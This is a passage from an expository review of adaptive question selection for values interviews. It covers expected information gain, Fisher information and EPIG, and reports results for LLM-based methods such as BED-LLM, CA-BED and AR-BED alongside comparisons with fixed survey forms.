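For question 1, the predicted chance of a yes is 55%, the average of 90% and 20%, so the answer has an entropy of 0.993 bits. The entropy would be 0.469 bits for someone known to put fairness first and 0.722 bits for someone known to put loyalty first. These average 0.595 bits, so the expected gain is about 0.40 bits.

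The first formula gives the same result. A yes would raise the probability that fairness comes first to 82%, leaving 0.68 bits of uncertainty. A no would make loyalty 89% probable, leaving 0.50 bits. Weighted by the 55% and 45% chances of those answers, the expected remaining uncertainty is 0.60 bits. The interviewer started with 1 bit, so the expected gain is 0.40 bits.

A simpler rule, called uncertainty sampling, asks the question whose answer is hardest to predict. It would choose question 2, but both kinds of respondent are equally likely to say yes or no to that question, so the answer gives the interviewer no information about which kind the respondent is. Question 3 is a poor choice because nearly everyone says yes to it.

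Uncertainty sampling works when values fully determine answers, because the second term of the formula is then zero for every question and EIG equals the entropy of the answer. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (2021) attributes to David MacKay the corresponding advice to choose measurements whose outcomes are as close as possible to equally likely. This advice suits a guessing game with truthful yes-or-no answers, but it works less well for moral questions, which may divide people for reasons unrelated to the values the interviewer wants to measure.

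*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) estimates EIG with a language model and illustrates the calculation with a game of Twenty Questions about a famous person. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal has an answer entropy of 0.89 bits but a gain of only 0.01, because the answer would be nearly as uncertain even if the player knew who the person was. Asking whether the person is European has a gain of 0.80.

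Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, simulated 1,000 people who chose between lotteries according to one of four economic theories, with some randomness in their choices. Selecting lotteries by information gain was better at identifying each person's theory than selecting them at random, while uncertainty sampling was significantly worse than random.

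Uncertainty sampling also ignores what an answer reveals about other questions. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AI assistants that ask new users what kind of responses they prefer. People who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too, so one answer can settle both questions. In the paper's tests with simulated users, though, most of the improvement came from a good model of how preferences go together. Choosing questions adaptively saved about one more question per conversation.

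Suppose the interviewer asks question 1 and the respondent says yes. The interviewer now gives fairness a probability of 82% and has to recalculate the expected gain of every question. A different dilemma with the same answer probabilities as question 1 would now have an expected gain of 0.26 bits instead of 0.40. Another yes would raise the probability of fairness to 95%, while a no would lower it to 36% and increase the interviewer's uncertainty from 0.68 to 0.94 bits. A single surprising answer can therefore increase uncertainty, but the expected uncertainty after an answer is never higher than the uncertainty before it, so EIG is never negative.

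The second dilemma must be new, because a respondent asked question 1 again would presumably repeat her answer, including any error in it. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) calls this kind of error persistent noise. Unlike some measurement error, it does not average out with repetition.

### Fisher information as a local approximation

EIG and Fisher information agree once the interviewer has a precise estimate. If the posterior is narrow, with variance σ², then

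EIG ≈ 0.72 × σ² × I(θ),

where I(θ) is the Fisher information at the estimate and 0.72 converts the result to bits. Since σ² is the same for every candidate question, both measures rank the questions identically.

Fisher information and EIG can give different results early in an interview. After the respondent answered no to item A, the item about football teams had twice the Fisher information of the item about perjury at her estimated position. EIG, which is calculated over the whole posterior, is about 0.07 bits for each item. The expected-variance rule also rated them about equal.

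Fisher information relies on a single estimate of the unknown θ, which Rainforth and colleagues see as a serious weakness. It has another weakness when the interviewer measures several values at once. Fisher information is then a matrix with a row and a column for each value, and the interviewer has to condense it into one number, such as its determinant. Different summaries can favour different questions, and some depend on how the researcher scaled the values. EIG is a single number however many values the interviewer measures, and rescaling the values doesn't change it.

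*Deep Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Li, Gibbons and Ročková, 2025) describes a simpler rule related to EIG, which is to choose the item whose probability of a yes varies most across the posterior. In the worked example, that probability is 0.9 or 0.2 for question 1, 0.98 or 0.96 for question 3, and always 0.5 for question 2, so the rule ranks the questions in the same order as EIG.

### Choosing what to learn about

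In active learning, where an algorithm chooses which data to collect for training a model, selecting by EIG with the model's parameters as θ is called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement). Houlsby and colleagues chose the name because the rule selects questions on which different parameter settings give confident but contradictory predictions. In the example, people who put fairness first and people who put loyalty first disagree sharply about the manager and hardly at all about the blind man.

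θ doesn't have to include everything in the response model. Houlsby and colleagues show how to separate the parameters of interest from nuisance parameters, which affect the answers but which nobody wants to measure. A respondent's general tendency to give high ratings is one. If the interviewer includes it in θ, it may spend questions on learning how freely she uses the top of the scale. If it leaves the tendency out of θ but keeps it in the model, it will ask about rating habits only when that helps it interpret her answers about values.

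### Predicting answers to other dilemmas

An interviewer that wants to predict how a respondent would judge new cases has a different target. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, proposed expected predictive information gain (EPIG) for this purpose. The researcher specifies a distribution of future questions ξ*, and the interviewer scores each candidate by how much it would, on average, reduce uncertainty about their answers y*:

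EPIG(ξ) = average over ξ* and y of [H(y* | ξ*) − H(y* | ξ*, y, ξ)].

Suppose the interviewer wants to know whether a respondent is loyal to her family and whether she is loyal to her country. The interviewer assigns each loyalty a 50% probability and treats the two as independent. (Zakharin and Bates found separate factors for clan and country.) It has one question about each loyalty. The country question gets a yes from 90% of people with that loyalty and 10% of those without it. The family question separates people less well, with rates of 80% and 20%. If θ covers both loyalties, the country question has the higher expected information gain, at 0.53 bits against 0.28.

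If the aim is to predict her verdicts on family dilemmas, such as the case of the brother's tax fraud, the question about her country doesn't help. The family question provides about 0.10 bits about her answer to a future family dilemma that also splits people 80% to 20%. That is less than the 0.28 bits it provides about the loyalty itself, because her future answer is partly unpredictable even to someone who knows her loyalties. If the future dilemmas also include some about her country, and those split people 90% to 10%, the question about her country becomes the better choice once they make up more than 23% of the total.

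EPIG requires the researcher to decide which future questions matter, and in what proportions. BALD doesn't require that decision because it treats all information about the parameters as equally useful. Bickford Smith and colleagues prove that this can fail badly, because in a sufficiently flexible model a series of observations can provide unlimited information about the parameters and almost none about the predictions of interest.

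Their experiments show the same problem. In one, an algorithm learned to classify points on a plane by choosing 50 to label from a pool of 100,000. BALD tended to pick points at the far edges, where test cases were rare, and did much worse than random selection. Its accuracy fell as the pool grew, because a bigger pool contains more unusual points. In another experiment, the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, but the pool contained all ten digits. EPIG did far better than BALD there. Its advantage was smaller when every image in the pool was relevant, and on some standard datasets it only matched BALD.

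These results come from images and sensor readings, and they apply only partly to values interviews. With a single loyalty scale and a few dozen tested items, learning θ and predicting answers are nearly the same task, so the choice between EIG and EPIG probably makes little difference. The choice matters more when the model has many dimensions or the pool of candidate questions is large and uneven.

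EPIG can also help predict answers to questions that the interviewer can't ask. Bickford Smith and colleagues mention that privacy and other ethical concerns may put some data off limits. An interviewer could try to predict how a respondent would judge a crime in her own family by asking only about strangers, provided it had data from other people linking the two kinds of answer.

### Making a decision

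The interview may also serve a choice that someone has to make. Suppose the interviewer is 82% sure that the respondent puts fairness first, and has to advise her whether to report a friend's cheating. It will base the advice on whichever value is more probable, and it considers both possible mistakes equally bad. It has two new questions:

| | Question 4 | Question 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of yes if fairness comes first | 0.50 | 0.99 |
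| Chance of yes if loyalty comes first | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| EIG in bits | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Probability of fairness after yes | 99% | 86% |
| Probability of fairness after no | 70% | 13% |

Question 4 has the higher EIG, but neither answer to it would change the advice. Question 5 has a 6% chance of getting a no, which would reverse the advice, while a yes would leave it unchanged. Asking question 5 therefore reduces the risk of advising her wrongly from 18% to 14%, so it is the better choice if only this decision matters.

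Houlsby and colleagues accept that the ultimate goal of most learning is good performance on the eventual task. They maximize information instead because how bad each mistake would be is often unknown or hard to quantify, and because calculating the expected benefit can take a lot of computation. That reasoning fits a general values interview, since the people conducting it can't foresee every use of the results. The case for scoring questions by their effect on the decision is stronger when an assistant needs to settle one specific matter for one user.

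A rule that selects questions by their value for a decision should look more than one question ahead. Two answers together may change a decision that neither could change alone, and a one-step rule would score both questions at zero. In the lottery simulation by Golovin and colleagues, always choosing the question with the highest immediate value for the decision did worse than choosing at random.

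### Planning several questions ahead

So far, the interviewer has always asked the question with the highest immediate expected gain, which is called greedy or myopic selection. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* attributes this rule to Lindley, who performed the experiment with the largest expected gain and continued until reaching a preset amount of information.

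The expected information gain of a whole interview is the sum of the expected gains of its successive questions. Greedy selection picks the question with the largest expected gain at each step, which can produce a smaller total if a less informative question would have made later ones more informative.

Suppose the interviewer can ask two more questions and estimates that the respondent is equally likely to favor fairness or loyalty. It can choose from several general dilemmas, each of which gets a yes from 80% of one group and 20% of the other. It can also choose a dilemma about family or one about work. Each of these gets a yes from 95% of one group and 5% of the other, but only if that part of life is the one that matters more to the respondent. Otherwise she answers at random. The interviewer can also ask which of the two matters more to her, but her answer alone reveals nothing about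 whether she favors fairness or loyalty.

| First question | Immediate gain | Best total after two questions |
|---|---|---|
| A general dilemma | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| The family dilemma | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Which matters more, family or work? | 0 | 0.71 |

A greedy interviewer, which chooses each question for its immediate expected information gain, asks the respondent two general dilemmas and gains 0.46 bits. An interviewer that plans ahead gains 0.71 bits by first asking what matters to the respondent and then choosing a dilemma that matches the answer.

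Finding the best plan by brute force is infeasible for a realistic item bank. With 57 yes-or-no items, ten questions allow about 44 trillion combinations of questions and answers. Researchers have therefore tried to work out how much worse greedy selection can be than the best plan.

*Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) proves that building a fixed set of questions by repeatedly adding the most informative one achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the information in the best set of the same size. The proof requires diminishing returns, also called submodularity, which means that adding questions to the set never makes another question more valuable. This holds when answers are independent of one another once θ is known, as item response theory assumes. It fails in the family and work example, where learning what matters to the respondent makes the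 next dilemma more valuable.

Adaptive questioning also has a guarantee when the answers contain no noise. Golovin and colleagues cite a proof that greedy selection then needs, on average, at most ln(1/p) + 1 times as many questions as the best plan, where p is the prior probability of the least likely hypothesis. If the six possible rankings of care, fairness and loyalty are equally likely, the limit is about 2.8 times. This is the worst case, and the usual loss may be far smaller.

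The guarantee disappears when answers are noisy, or when the interviewer wants to know only which group a respondent belongs to. Golovin and colleagues constructed cases with n hypotheses in which greedy information gain needs on the order of n/log n times as many questions as the best plan, because some questions are useful only in combination. Their alternative rule scores a question by how many pairs of hypotheses it would separate, counting only pairs that lead to different conclusions. It has a guarantee similar to the noise-free one. In the lottery simulation, a fast approximation of this rule beat information gain when the researchers fixed the parameters of each economic theory, but did slightly worse when the parameters were uncertain, as they would be for real people.

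*Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) proves that greedy selection stays close to the best possible result, even with persistent noise, as long as the noisy answers still separate the hypotheses well enough. When they don't, greedy selection can fail to pick informative questions at all. Moral dilemmas are closer to this second case when people with different values answer them in nearly the same way.

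Experiments suggest that planning ahead improves question selection, though often modestly. Li and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated test-takers to choose questions that would finish the test in as few items as possible. They used a bank of 57 items for detecting cognitive impairment, calibrated on 730 people. The network needed 11.2 items on average to reach a standard error of 0.4, compared with 12.6 for greedy information gain, the next-best method. One possible reason is that greedy rules use up the most discriminating items early, while some testing researchers recommend saving them until the program has a more accurate estimate of the person's trait level.

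*Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (Wang, Zollo and colleagues, 2025) tested planning on recorded answers to political polls and mathematics questions, and on Twenty Questions. The task was to choose questions from a set of 20, then predict a person's answers to five others. The planner took the questions with the highest immediate gain, simulated several continuations of the interview for each, and chose the question with the best average result. In every comparison, it predicted the answers more accurately than greedy selection, which in turn beat random selection.

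Simulating continuations makes the respondent wait. Rainforth and colleagues describe methods that instead plan in advance, by training a network on simulated experiments to choose each question directly from the answers so far. Training takes a lot of computation, but the trained network can be used with any number of people and picks each question almost instantly. Both approaches rely on the response model for several steps instead of one, so errors in the model can affect their choices more. A network like the one Li and colleagues trained can also choose only from the items in its bank, so it is poorly suited to an interviewer that composes new questions during the conversation.

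## How language models write and score questions

An interviewer that writes its own questions has no calibrated item bank, so in most recent systems a language model writes short descriptions of who the respondent might be, writes questions to distinguish between them, and estimates how a person fitting each description would answer. The formula for expected information gain (EIG) stays the same, but its probabilities come from the model instead of a calibration sample.

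With a language model, the latent value θ can be a paragraph that describes someone as "loyal to her family until somebody gets hurt", which no single loyalty score could express. Nobody can list every possible paragraph, so the interviewer has to work with a small sample, and the result depends on whether that sample includes a description close to the person's actual values.

### BED-LLM step by step

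Choudhury and colleagues built BED-LLM, a program that uses an existing language model without extra training. The example below follows their procedure to choose one question about care and loyalty. The respondent, the dilemma and the probabilities are invented.

Suppose the respondent has answered one question so far, and said it was wrong for a man to report his brother's tax fraud. The program asks the model for a varied list of descriptions that fit this answer, and gets four:

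1. Loyalty to family and friends comes first, whoever gets hurt.
2. Loyalty comes first until somebody gets hurt.
3. Preventing suffering comes first, and prosecuting the brother would hurt his children.
4. Relatives deserve no special treatment.

For each description, the model then estimates how likely such a person would be to give each of the respondent's answers so far, and the program rejects the description if any estimate is below 20%. Someone who thinks relatives deserve no special treatment probably wouldn't object to the man's report, so the program drops that description and gives the other three equal weight. In the experiments, the program asked the model for more hypotheses if fewer than 15 remained in a guessing game or fewer than five in a test about films.

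Next, the model proposes multiple-choice questions, 15 at a time in the guessing game and eight in the film test. With fixed options, the program can usually read the answer probabilities from those the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and so on. Suppose one candidate question is about a nurse who discovers that her closest friend on the ward has been making mistakes that injure patients. The model predicts these answers:

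| What should the nurse do? | Loyalty first | Loyal until somebody gets hurt | Care first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report her friend now | 5% | 30% | 80% |
| Warn her, and report any further mistake | 35% | 65% | 15% |
| Say nothing | 60% | 5% | 5% |

Averaging the three columns gives a predicted answer distribution with an entropy of 1.55 bits. The columns have an average entropy of 1.07 bits, so the question's EIG is the difference, 0.48 bits.

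Another candidate question is whether people who can afford it should give a tenth of their income to charity. Suppose the model predicts nearly the same mix of answers for all three descriptions, which gives an EIG of only 0.02 bits. The program therefore asks the question about the nurse.

If the respondent says the nurse should warn her friend, the program adds that answer to the record and repeats the rejection step. A care-first person had only a 15% chance of saying this, so the program rejects that description. The two loyalty descriptions stay at 50% each until the model adds new ones. Bayes' rule would have kept all three descriptions, giving 30% to "loyalty first", 57% to "loyal until somebody gets hurt" and 13% to "care first".

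The program may not need many more than three descriptions. In one game that Choudhury and colleagues examined, five candidate questions ranked the same with 10 hypotheses as with 85. They also found it best to predict each answer from only the description and the question, leaving out the earlier conversation. Including the conversation lowered the success rate in 13 of 15 comparisons, though often by only a few points.

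### Why the model does not update its own beliefs

Choudhury and colleagues advise against showing the model the whole conversation and asking what kind of person the respondent is. This would be simpler, but the models they tested were overconfident and sometimes failed to use earlier answers.

The researchers demonstrated the overconfidence with a game about famous people. After two questions and answers, they asked the model 200 separate times to name a random person who fitted the clues, avoiding the most obvious names. Many people would have fitted, but the model kept naming the same few, such as Vincent van Gogh. In another game, the answers had already established that the person was male, but after one more question, GPT-4o-mini's 15 suggestions included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. Both problems grew worse as conversations got longer.

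Choudhury and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, a good interviewer asks questions that differ a lot from one another, which makes the answers harder for a model to combine. Second, much of what looks like learning from a prompt may be the model recognizing a task from its training data, which does little to help it predict a stranger's preferences.

Overconfidence is especially harmful when the model's predictions also determine what to ask. Suppose nearly every description of the woman who objected to the tax report says she is traditional and puts family first. The nurse question will then appear almost uninformative, because the model already predicts her answer with near certainty. The interviewer won't ask it, and so won't find out that she objected for the sake of the brother's children.

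BED-LLM reduces this problem by asking for many varied descriptions in a single list and ignoring the probability the model assigns to each one. The drawback for measuring values is that the starting probabilities then depend on the mix of descriptions in the list. If six of ten descriptions put care first, the interviewer effectively starts with a 60% probability that the respondent does too, however common that is among real people. A prior based on a survey would instead reflect how common it is among the people surveyed.

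To estimate EIG, the program can either give the model a description and ask for the likely answer, or give it an answer and ask for the likely description. Both approaches would produce the same EIG if the model's probabilities were consistent with each other. Language models' probabilities are not, so the choice matters. Choudhury and colleagues ask for the answer, because probabilities over a few options are a sensible measure of uncertainty, while the probability of a whole paragraph depends heavily on its wording.

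### Results in 20 Questions

The main test was a guessing game whose targets were 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 miscellaneous things. One language model asked up to 20 questions, and a second, which was given the target, answered them. The questioner didn't have a list of possible targets. On average, BED-LLM raised the success rate by 37.4 percentage points over plain prompting, in which the model picks the next question itself. The rate didn't fall for any combination of model and category, and it more than doubled for over half of them.

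Choudhury and colleagues also changed one part of BED-LLM at a time. These are the success rates with GPT-4o, which have standard errors of up to 5 points:

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Prompting with written reasoning before each question | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| BED-LLM, choosing the least predictable answer instead of the highest EIG | 88% | 64% | 49% |
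| BED-LLM, with the model picking the question by its own judgment | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| BED-LLM, with uncertainty measured over hypotheses instead of answers | 70% | 55% | 26% |
| BED-LLM, without rejecting contradictory hypotheses | 25% | 52% | 19% |

Rejecting contradictions improved results the most. Without it, the method did worse than plain prompting on animals and things. The model also did much worse when it had the same hypotheses and candidate questions but chose a question itself, without an explicit EIG calculation.

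All six questioner models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at both updating on answers and choosing questions. The advantage over other methods shrank when one model played for up to 50 questions, because most methods eventually solved the easier cases. This matters less for values interviews, which usually have to be short.

A bigger difference is that most questions about an animal have a correct answer, whereas people with the same values often answer differently.

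### A test with film preferences

The film test is closer to a values interview, because it involves a person's tastes. Choudhury and colleagues took the film ratings of 200 real users and had a language model turn each user's ratings into a one-paragraph profile of their taste. A second model played the user and used the profile to answer five multiple-choice questions, each with four specific options and "none of the above". After every answer, the questioner recommended ten films, and the model playing the user rated from 1 to 5 how well they suited the profile.

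BED-LLM's recommendations received higher ratings than those from plain prompting, but the improvement was smaller than in the guessing game. The improvement was clearest when the questioner and the simulated user were models from different families. This is encouraging because a real respondent will also differ from how the questioner models her. Choosing the question with the least predictable answer did no better than plain prompting.

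All the users in this test were simulated, so no real person answered a question or watched a recommended film. The same model generated the users' answers and graded the result. The simulated users were also unusually easy to interview because each had a fixed and fairly complete description of her taste. A real person considering the nurse's dilemma may not have a settled view until someone asks, and she may answer differently a week later.

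### Keeping doubtful hypotheses

Moral answers are noisy enough to make BED-LLM's rejection rule risky. Suppose an interview has five yes-or-no questions, and the true description of the respondent has a 90% chance of predicting each answer correctly. The rule would reject this description after a single wrong prediction, so it would keep the description through all five questions only 59% of the time, although the model might suggest it again later.

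*CA-BED* (Arnould, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) uses gradual updates instead. Its program starts with a fixed list of hypotheses and uses Bayes' rule to adjust the probability of each after every answer. The language model outputs the answer probabilities as numbers, and the program moves them partway towards treating all answers as equally likely, in case the model is overconfident. An answer that doesn't fit a hypothesis then lowers that hypothesis's probability without ruling it out. The program also simulates the possible answers to three candidate questions and the follow-ups to each. It stops when one hypothesis reaches 80% probability or the questions run out.

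The researchers tested CA-BED on the game 20 Questions with 111 possible targets and on 100 murder mysteries with five suspects each. DeepSeek-V3.2 both asked and answered the questions. The researchers compared CA-BED with plain prompting and with Uncertainty of Thoughts, an earlier planning method that eliminates every hypothesis an answer contradicts.

| Method | Murder mysteries solved | 20 Questions solved |
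|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 27.6% | 57.7% |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 29.0% | 60.4% |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts with softened updates | 33.0% | 90.1% |
| CA-BED | 46.0% | 82.9% |
| CA-BED with multiple-choice answers | 38.0% | 89.2% |

In 20 Questions, softening the updates alone raised the older method from 60.4% to 90.1%, above CA-BED, but it needed an average of 12.8 questions instead of 7.2. CA-BED kept a lead in the murder mysteries, where the evidence is more ambiguous, although with 100 cases the margin of error is roughly 10 points either way.

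Multiple-choice answers shortened the average game of 20 Questions from 12.8 to 8.8 questions and raised the success rate, but they lowered the success rate in the mysteries. Arnould and colleagues think it fell because the model couldn't write mutually exclusive answers. The same mistake is easy to make with moral dilemmas. If the nurse's options were "protect the patients" and "talk to her friend first", a respondent could reasonably want both, and the update would depend on which one the respondent happened to pick.

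They also gave the finished conversations to a separate reasoning model and asked it to solve the cases. It solved 94.9% of the mysteries from the plain-prompting transcripts but only 43.0% from the CA-BED transcripts. This may be because plain prompting produces more direct guesses, and a confirmed guess reveals the answer. But the plain questioner had the same information and still solved only 27.6%. CA-BED's advantage in the mysteries may therefore come more from how it draws conclusions than from the questions it asks.

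### Learning from past respondents

BED-LLM and CA-BED rely on a general-purpose language model to predict how people answer. Wang and colleagues instead trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on real answers. They combined each past respondent's questions and answers into one text, in random order, and trained the model to predict each answer from the ones before it. For a new respondent, the program uses expected predictive information gain (EPIG) to choose the questions whose answers are expected to help most in predicting the answers to questions it won't get to ask.

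In this approach, the model learns directly which answers go together. It doesn't need descriptions of people, and nobody has to decide whether loyalty is one dimension or two.

In the test on 1,498 questions from American political polls, the trained model correctly predicted 60% of a respondent's other answers after four questions. A model trained differently, which selected the questions most similar in meaning to the targets, reached 50%, and the original model with random questions reached 41%. The trained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, and both rose as it received more answers.

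The differences between those three figures reflect both better training and better question selection. Wang and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing information gain with random selection, using the same trained model. Selection helped most with unusual opinions. When a respondent gave an answer that fewer than 30% of people chose, the relative gain in accuracy was about five times as large as for all questions together. So choosing questions well may mainly benefit people whose values differ from the majority's.

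In a guessing-game dataset, selecting questions by information gain made the untrained model perform worse. On the hardest targets, its accuracy was almost 15% lower than with random questions. This fits Choudhury and colleagues' warning, because the untrained model updated only from the conversation. When a model's probabilities are poor, the question with the highest estimated gain may be the one with the least accurate estimate.

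The political answers came from real people, unlike those in the BED-LLM and CA-BED experiments, but the test only replayed recorded answers. The researchers held out respondents for testing, not questions, so it is unclear how well such a model would predict answers to a newly written dilemma. Using one in a values interview would mainly require a large set of past answers to moral questions.

### Training a model to ask good questions

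Calculating EIG during the interview is slow. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) reports that BED-LLM took an average of 2,376 seconds per guessing game, or about two minutes per question if the game goes to 20 questions. Few respondents would wait that long. Researchers again avoid the delay by doing the calculation in advance, which they call amortization. Here, they reward the model during training for asking informative questions. Unlike a network tied to an item bank, the trained model can still compose new questions.

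In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) trained two models this way on 20 Questions. Their method, ASIG, rewards each question for its EIG, which it estimates much as BED-LLM does. It also rewards correct guesses and penalizes every turn without one. They tested the models on animals and plants, which were not among the 20 training categories.

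ASIG more than doubled the success rate of a model with 7 billion parameters, but improved a model with 14 billion by only 4.2 points on animals and 1.8 on plants. It was 25 to 36 times faster than BED-LLM and beat it in two of the four combinations of model and category. Part of the smaller model's improvement may come from guessing sooner, since it named specific targets more often after training. Hartmann and colleagues leave it to future work to separate the effects of the two rewards.

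In ASIG, the model being trained also supplies the hypotheses and answer probabilities used to calculate its reward, so its blind spots affect what it learns. Kriz and colleagues avoid this in their method, AR-BED, by using a fixed list of 200 animals and having a separate, stronger model, GPT-5, estimate how likely each answer would be for each animal. The model being trained, Gemma 4 E4B, is much smaller. It writes out its reasoning before each question, and training rewards reasoning that leads to questions with high EIG.

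Training the small model only on animals also helped it solve more games about plants, celebrities and countries. Telling the untrained model to reason first made it worse in every category, so the improvement came from the training, not from reasoning alone. AR-BED also beat BED-LLM and ASIG in most categories. It took 39 seconds per game, while BED-LLM took about 61 times as long.

BED-LLM looks much weaker in these newer comparisons than in the original experiments. Kriz and colleagues found only a modest improvement over the same model without it, and Hartmann and colleagues' version did worse than plain prompting on animals with the larger model. Choudhury and colleagues had raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success on animals from 8% to 63%, so the method can work with a small model. Its benefit may depend on the model and on details such as the prompts.

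Both groups also tried MediQ, a simulated medical consultation in which one model questions another that plays the patient and can see the patient's record. After training only on 20 Questions, ASIG's smaller model improved from 46.7% to 47.6% correct diagnoses, and its larger model from 54.1% to 54.2%. After Kriz and colleagues trained their model on guessing games about diseases, its accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.7% on 95 dermatology cases and from 84.8% to 90.2% on 92 cases from other specialties. Those gains are only four and five extra correct cases, which could easily be due to chance. There is little evidence so far that skill at guessing games carries over to other kinds of interview.

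AR-BED can also reward a question for making later questions more informative. In an artificial task where the program first had to get context that was useless by itself, training with a reward that covered two questions worked much better than training with one that covered a single question. Asking a respondent whether family or work matters more, then using the answer to choose a dilemma, has the same structure. Planning ahead helped less in ordinary guessing games.

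A model can also learn to ask questions without calculating information gain. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that removes details one at a time from a complete profile of a film viewer, from the most specific to the most general, and trains a model to ask the question that would restore each one. The model learns to ask about broad preferences, such as favourite genres, before specific ones, such as directors. This order is natural for a conversation, but the training does not favour questions whose answers are hard to predict. In the tests, simulated users answered the model's questions.

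With any of these methods, what the model learns depends on its training examples. Kriz and colleagues trained one version of AR-BED using only mammals, then tested it on all kinds of animals. During training, "Is it a mammal?" had earned no reward, because the answer was always yes. On animals that weren't mammals, this version did worse than an untrained model. Even on mammals, it did worse than a version trained on a broader range of animals. A values interviewer trained only on people who care deeply about their families could fail in the same way, because asking whether family matters would never have earned a reward.

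## What adaptive selection saves respondents

An adaptive interview can often match a fixed questionnaire with fewer questions. In the studies below, the saving ranges from 40% of the questions to almost none, depending on how good the fixed questionnaire was and how well the response model described the respondents. In every study the program chose from a prewritten set of questions, so the studies don't test follow-up questions that an AI interviewer writes itself.

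### Compared with ordinary short forms

Montgomery and Cutler measured the savings most directly. They gave their 64 calibrated political knowledge questions to 820 new respondents, again from Mechanical Turk. Of these, 401 started with a fixed form of ten questions and 419 started with ten questions that the program chose. Everyone then answered the other 54 questions in random order, so Montgomery and Cutler could compare each person's score on the first ten questions with their score on all 64. The fixed form was a strong baseline because they had picked questions that discriminated well and covered a range of difficulty.

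The adaptive version was more accurate than the fixed one at three, five, seven and ten questions. Six adaptive questions also did better than ten fixed ones, which means 40% fewer questions for respondents. The adaptive version separated people more finely too. After five questions, the fixed version had put 21% of its respondents in the top or bottom group, compared with 5% for the adaptive version.

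The adaptive scores also seemed more strongly related to political behaviour, though not on every measure. Moving from the lowest to the highest five-question score was associated with a rise of 2.08 points on a four-point scale of political interest, compared with 1.31 points for the fixed form. Some of that difference comes from the scaling, since the distance between the lowest and highest scores depends on how far each form spreads people out. The share of variation explained is a fairer comparison. The adaptive form explained more of the variation in people's interest in politics (26% against 20%) and their attention to it (21% against 17%), but less of the variation in how often they discussed it (19% against 23%).

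Factual knowledge also suits adaptive testing well. The easiest question in the battery was how long a president's term lasts, and the hardest was which of four items the federal government spends most on. Someone who misses the easy one will probably miss the hard one too, so a fixed form wastes many questions. A fixed form made up of agree-disagree items about values wastes fewer. The four-option tax fraud statement, for instance, was nearly as informative about a very loyal person as about an average one. Montgomery and Cutler suspected that adaptive selection might offer little advantage for such items.

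Montgomery and Rossiter tested that with five personality and attitude scales. They calibrated the items on 1,204 people, then randomly assigned 1,335 others to an adaptive form or to the fixed form that the American National Election Study uses. The errors in the table are typical distances from the full-battery score, in units of about one standard deviation.

| Scale | Questions | Error, fixed form | Error, adaptive form |
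|---|---|---|---|
| Need for affect (seeking out emotions) | 4 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Need to evaluate (readily forming opinions) | 3 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Need for cognition (enjoying thinking) | 2 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Social dominance (support for hierarchy) | 2 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Right-wing authoritarianism | 5 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Adaptive selection helped on four of the five scales, although the evidence is weaker for the need to evaluate scale than for the other three. On the fifth, need for cognition, it made no real difference, and it did slightly worse by another measure of error. A program that asks only two questions can adapt only once, when it chooses the second question.

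These differences amount to a saving of about one question per scale. This estimate assumes that squared error falls in proportion to the number of questions, which is only a rough guide for forms this short. On that assumption, the fixed authoritarianism form would need about six questions to match five adaptive ones, and the fixed form for need for affect would need five or six to match four. An interviewer with separate short scales for care, fairness and loyalty might save three questions in total.

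Longer forms gain more from adaptive selection. When Montgomery and Rossiter replayed recorded answers to a 40-item narcissism inventory, 16 adaptive items had an error of 0.18, compared with 0.27 for the published 16-item form. For a scale of interest in rules and systems, 25 adaptive items had an error of 0.13, compared with 0.17. But few surveys have room for 16 questions on one trait.

Calibrating the questions reduces the saving. In Montgomery and Cutler's study, 810 people answered 70 questions each before anyone took an adaptive test, a total of 56,700 answers. If each later respondent answers four fewer questions, it takes about 14,000 respondents to save that many answers. This overstates the extra burden, since a good fixed form also needs a pilot sample and researchers can share calibrated question banks. But for a single survey of a thousand people with its own new loyalty questions,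 adaptive selection will probably take more of respondents' time overall than it saves.

### Compared with the best fixed test

An adaptive test has two advantages over most published short forms. It adjusts to the respondent, and an algorithm picks its items for their statistical information. An algorithm can also pick the items for a fixed form, so the best way to measure the benefit of adapting is to compare the adaptive test with a fixed form built by the same algorithm.

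*Multidimensional Forced-Choice CAT With Dominance Items* (Lin, Brown and Williams, 2022) compared adaptive and fixed question selection among people who had come to a website to practise for pre-employment tests. Each participant saw 120 pairs of adjectives and chose the one in each pair that described them better. The answers measured six personality traits, including honesty-humility and agreeableness. The adaptive version picked each pair using its current estimate of the person's traits. The fixed version used the same selection rule but treated everyone as exactly average throughout. Removing careless and repeat participants left 1,150 people.

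Adaptive selection reduced the standard error very little. The largest improvement was on emotionality, where the average standard error fell from 0.516 to 0.502. On honesty-humility it fell from 0.529 to 0.527. Even the emotionality improvement only equals the gain from fewer than ten extra pairs in a test of 120. In shorter tests, the adaptive version had no notable advantage.

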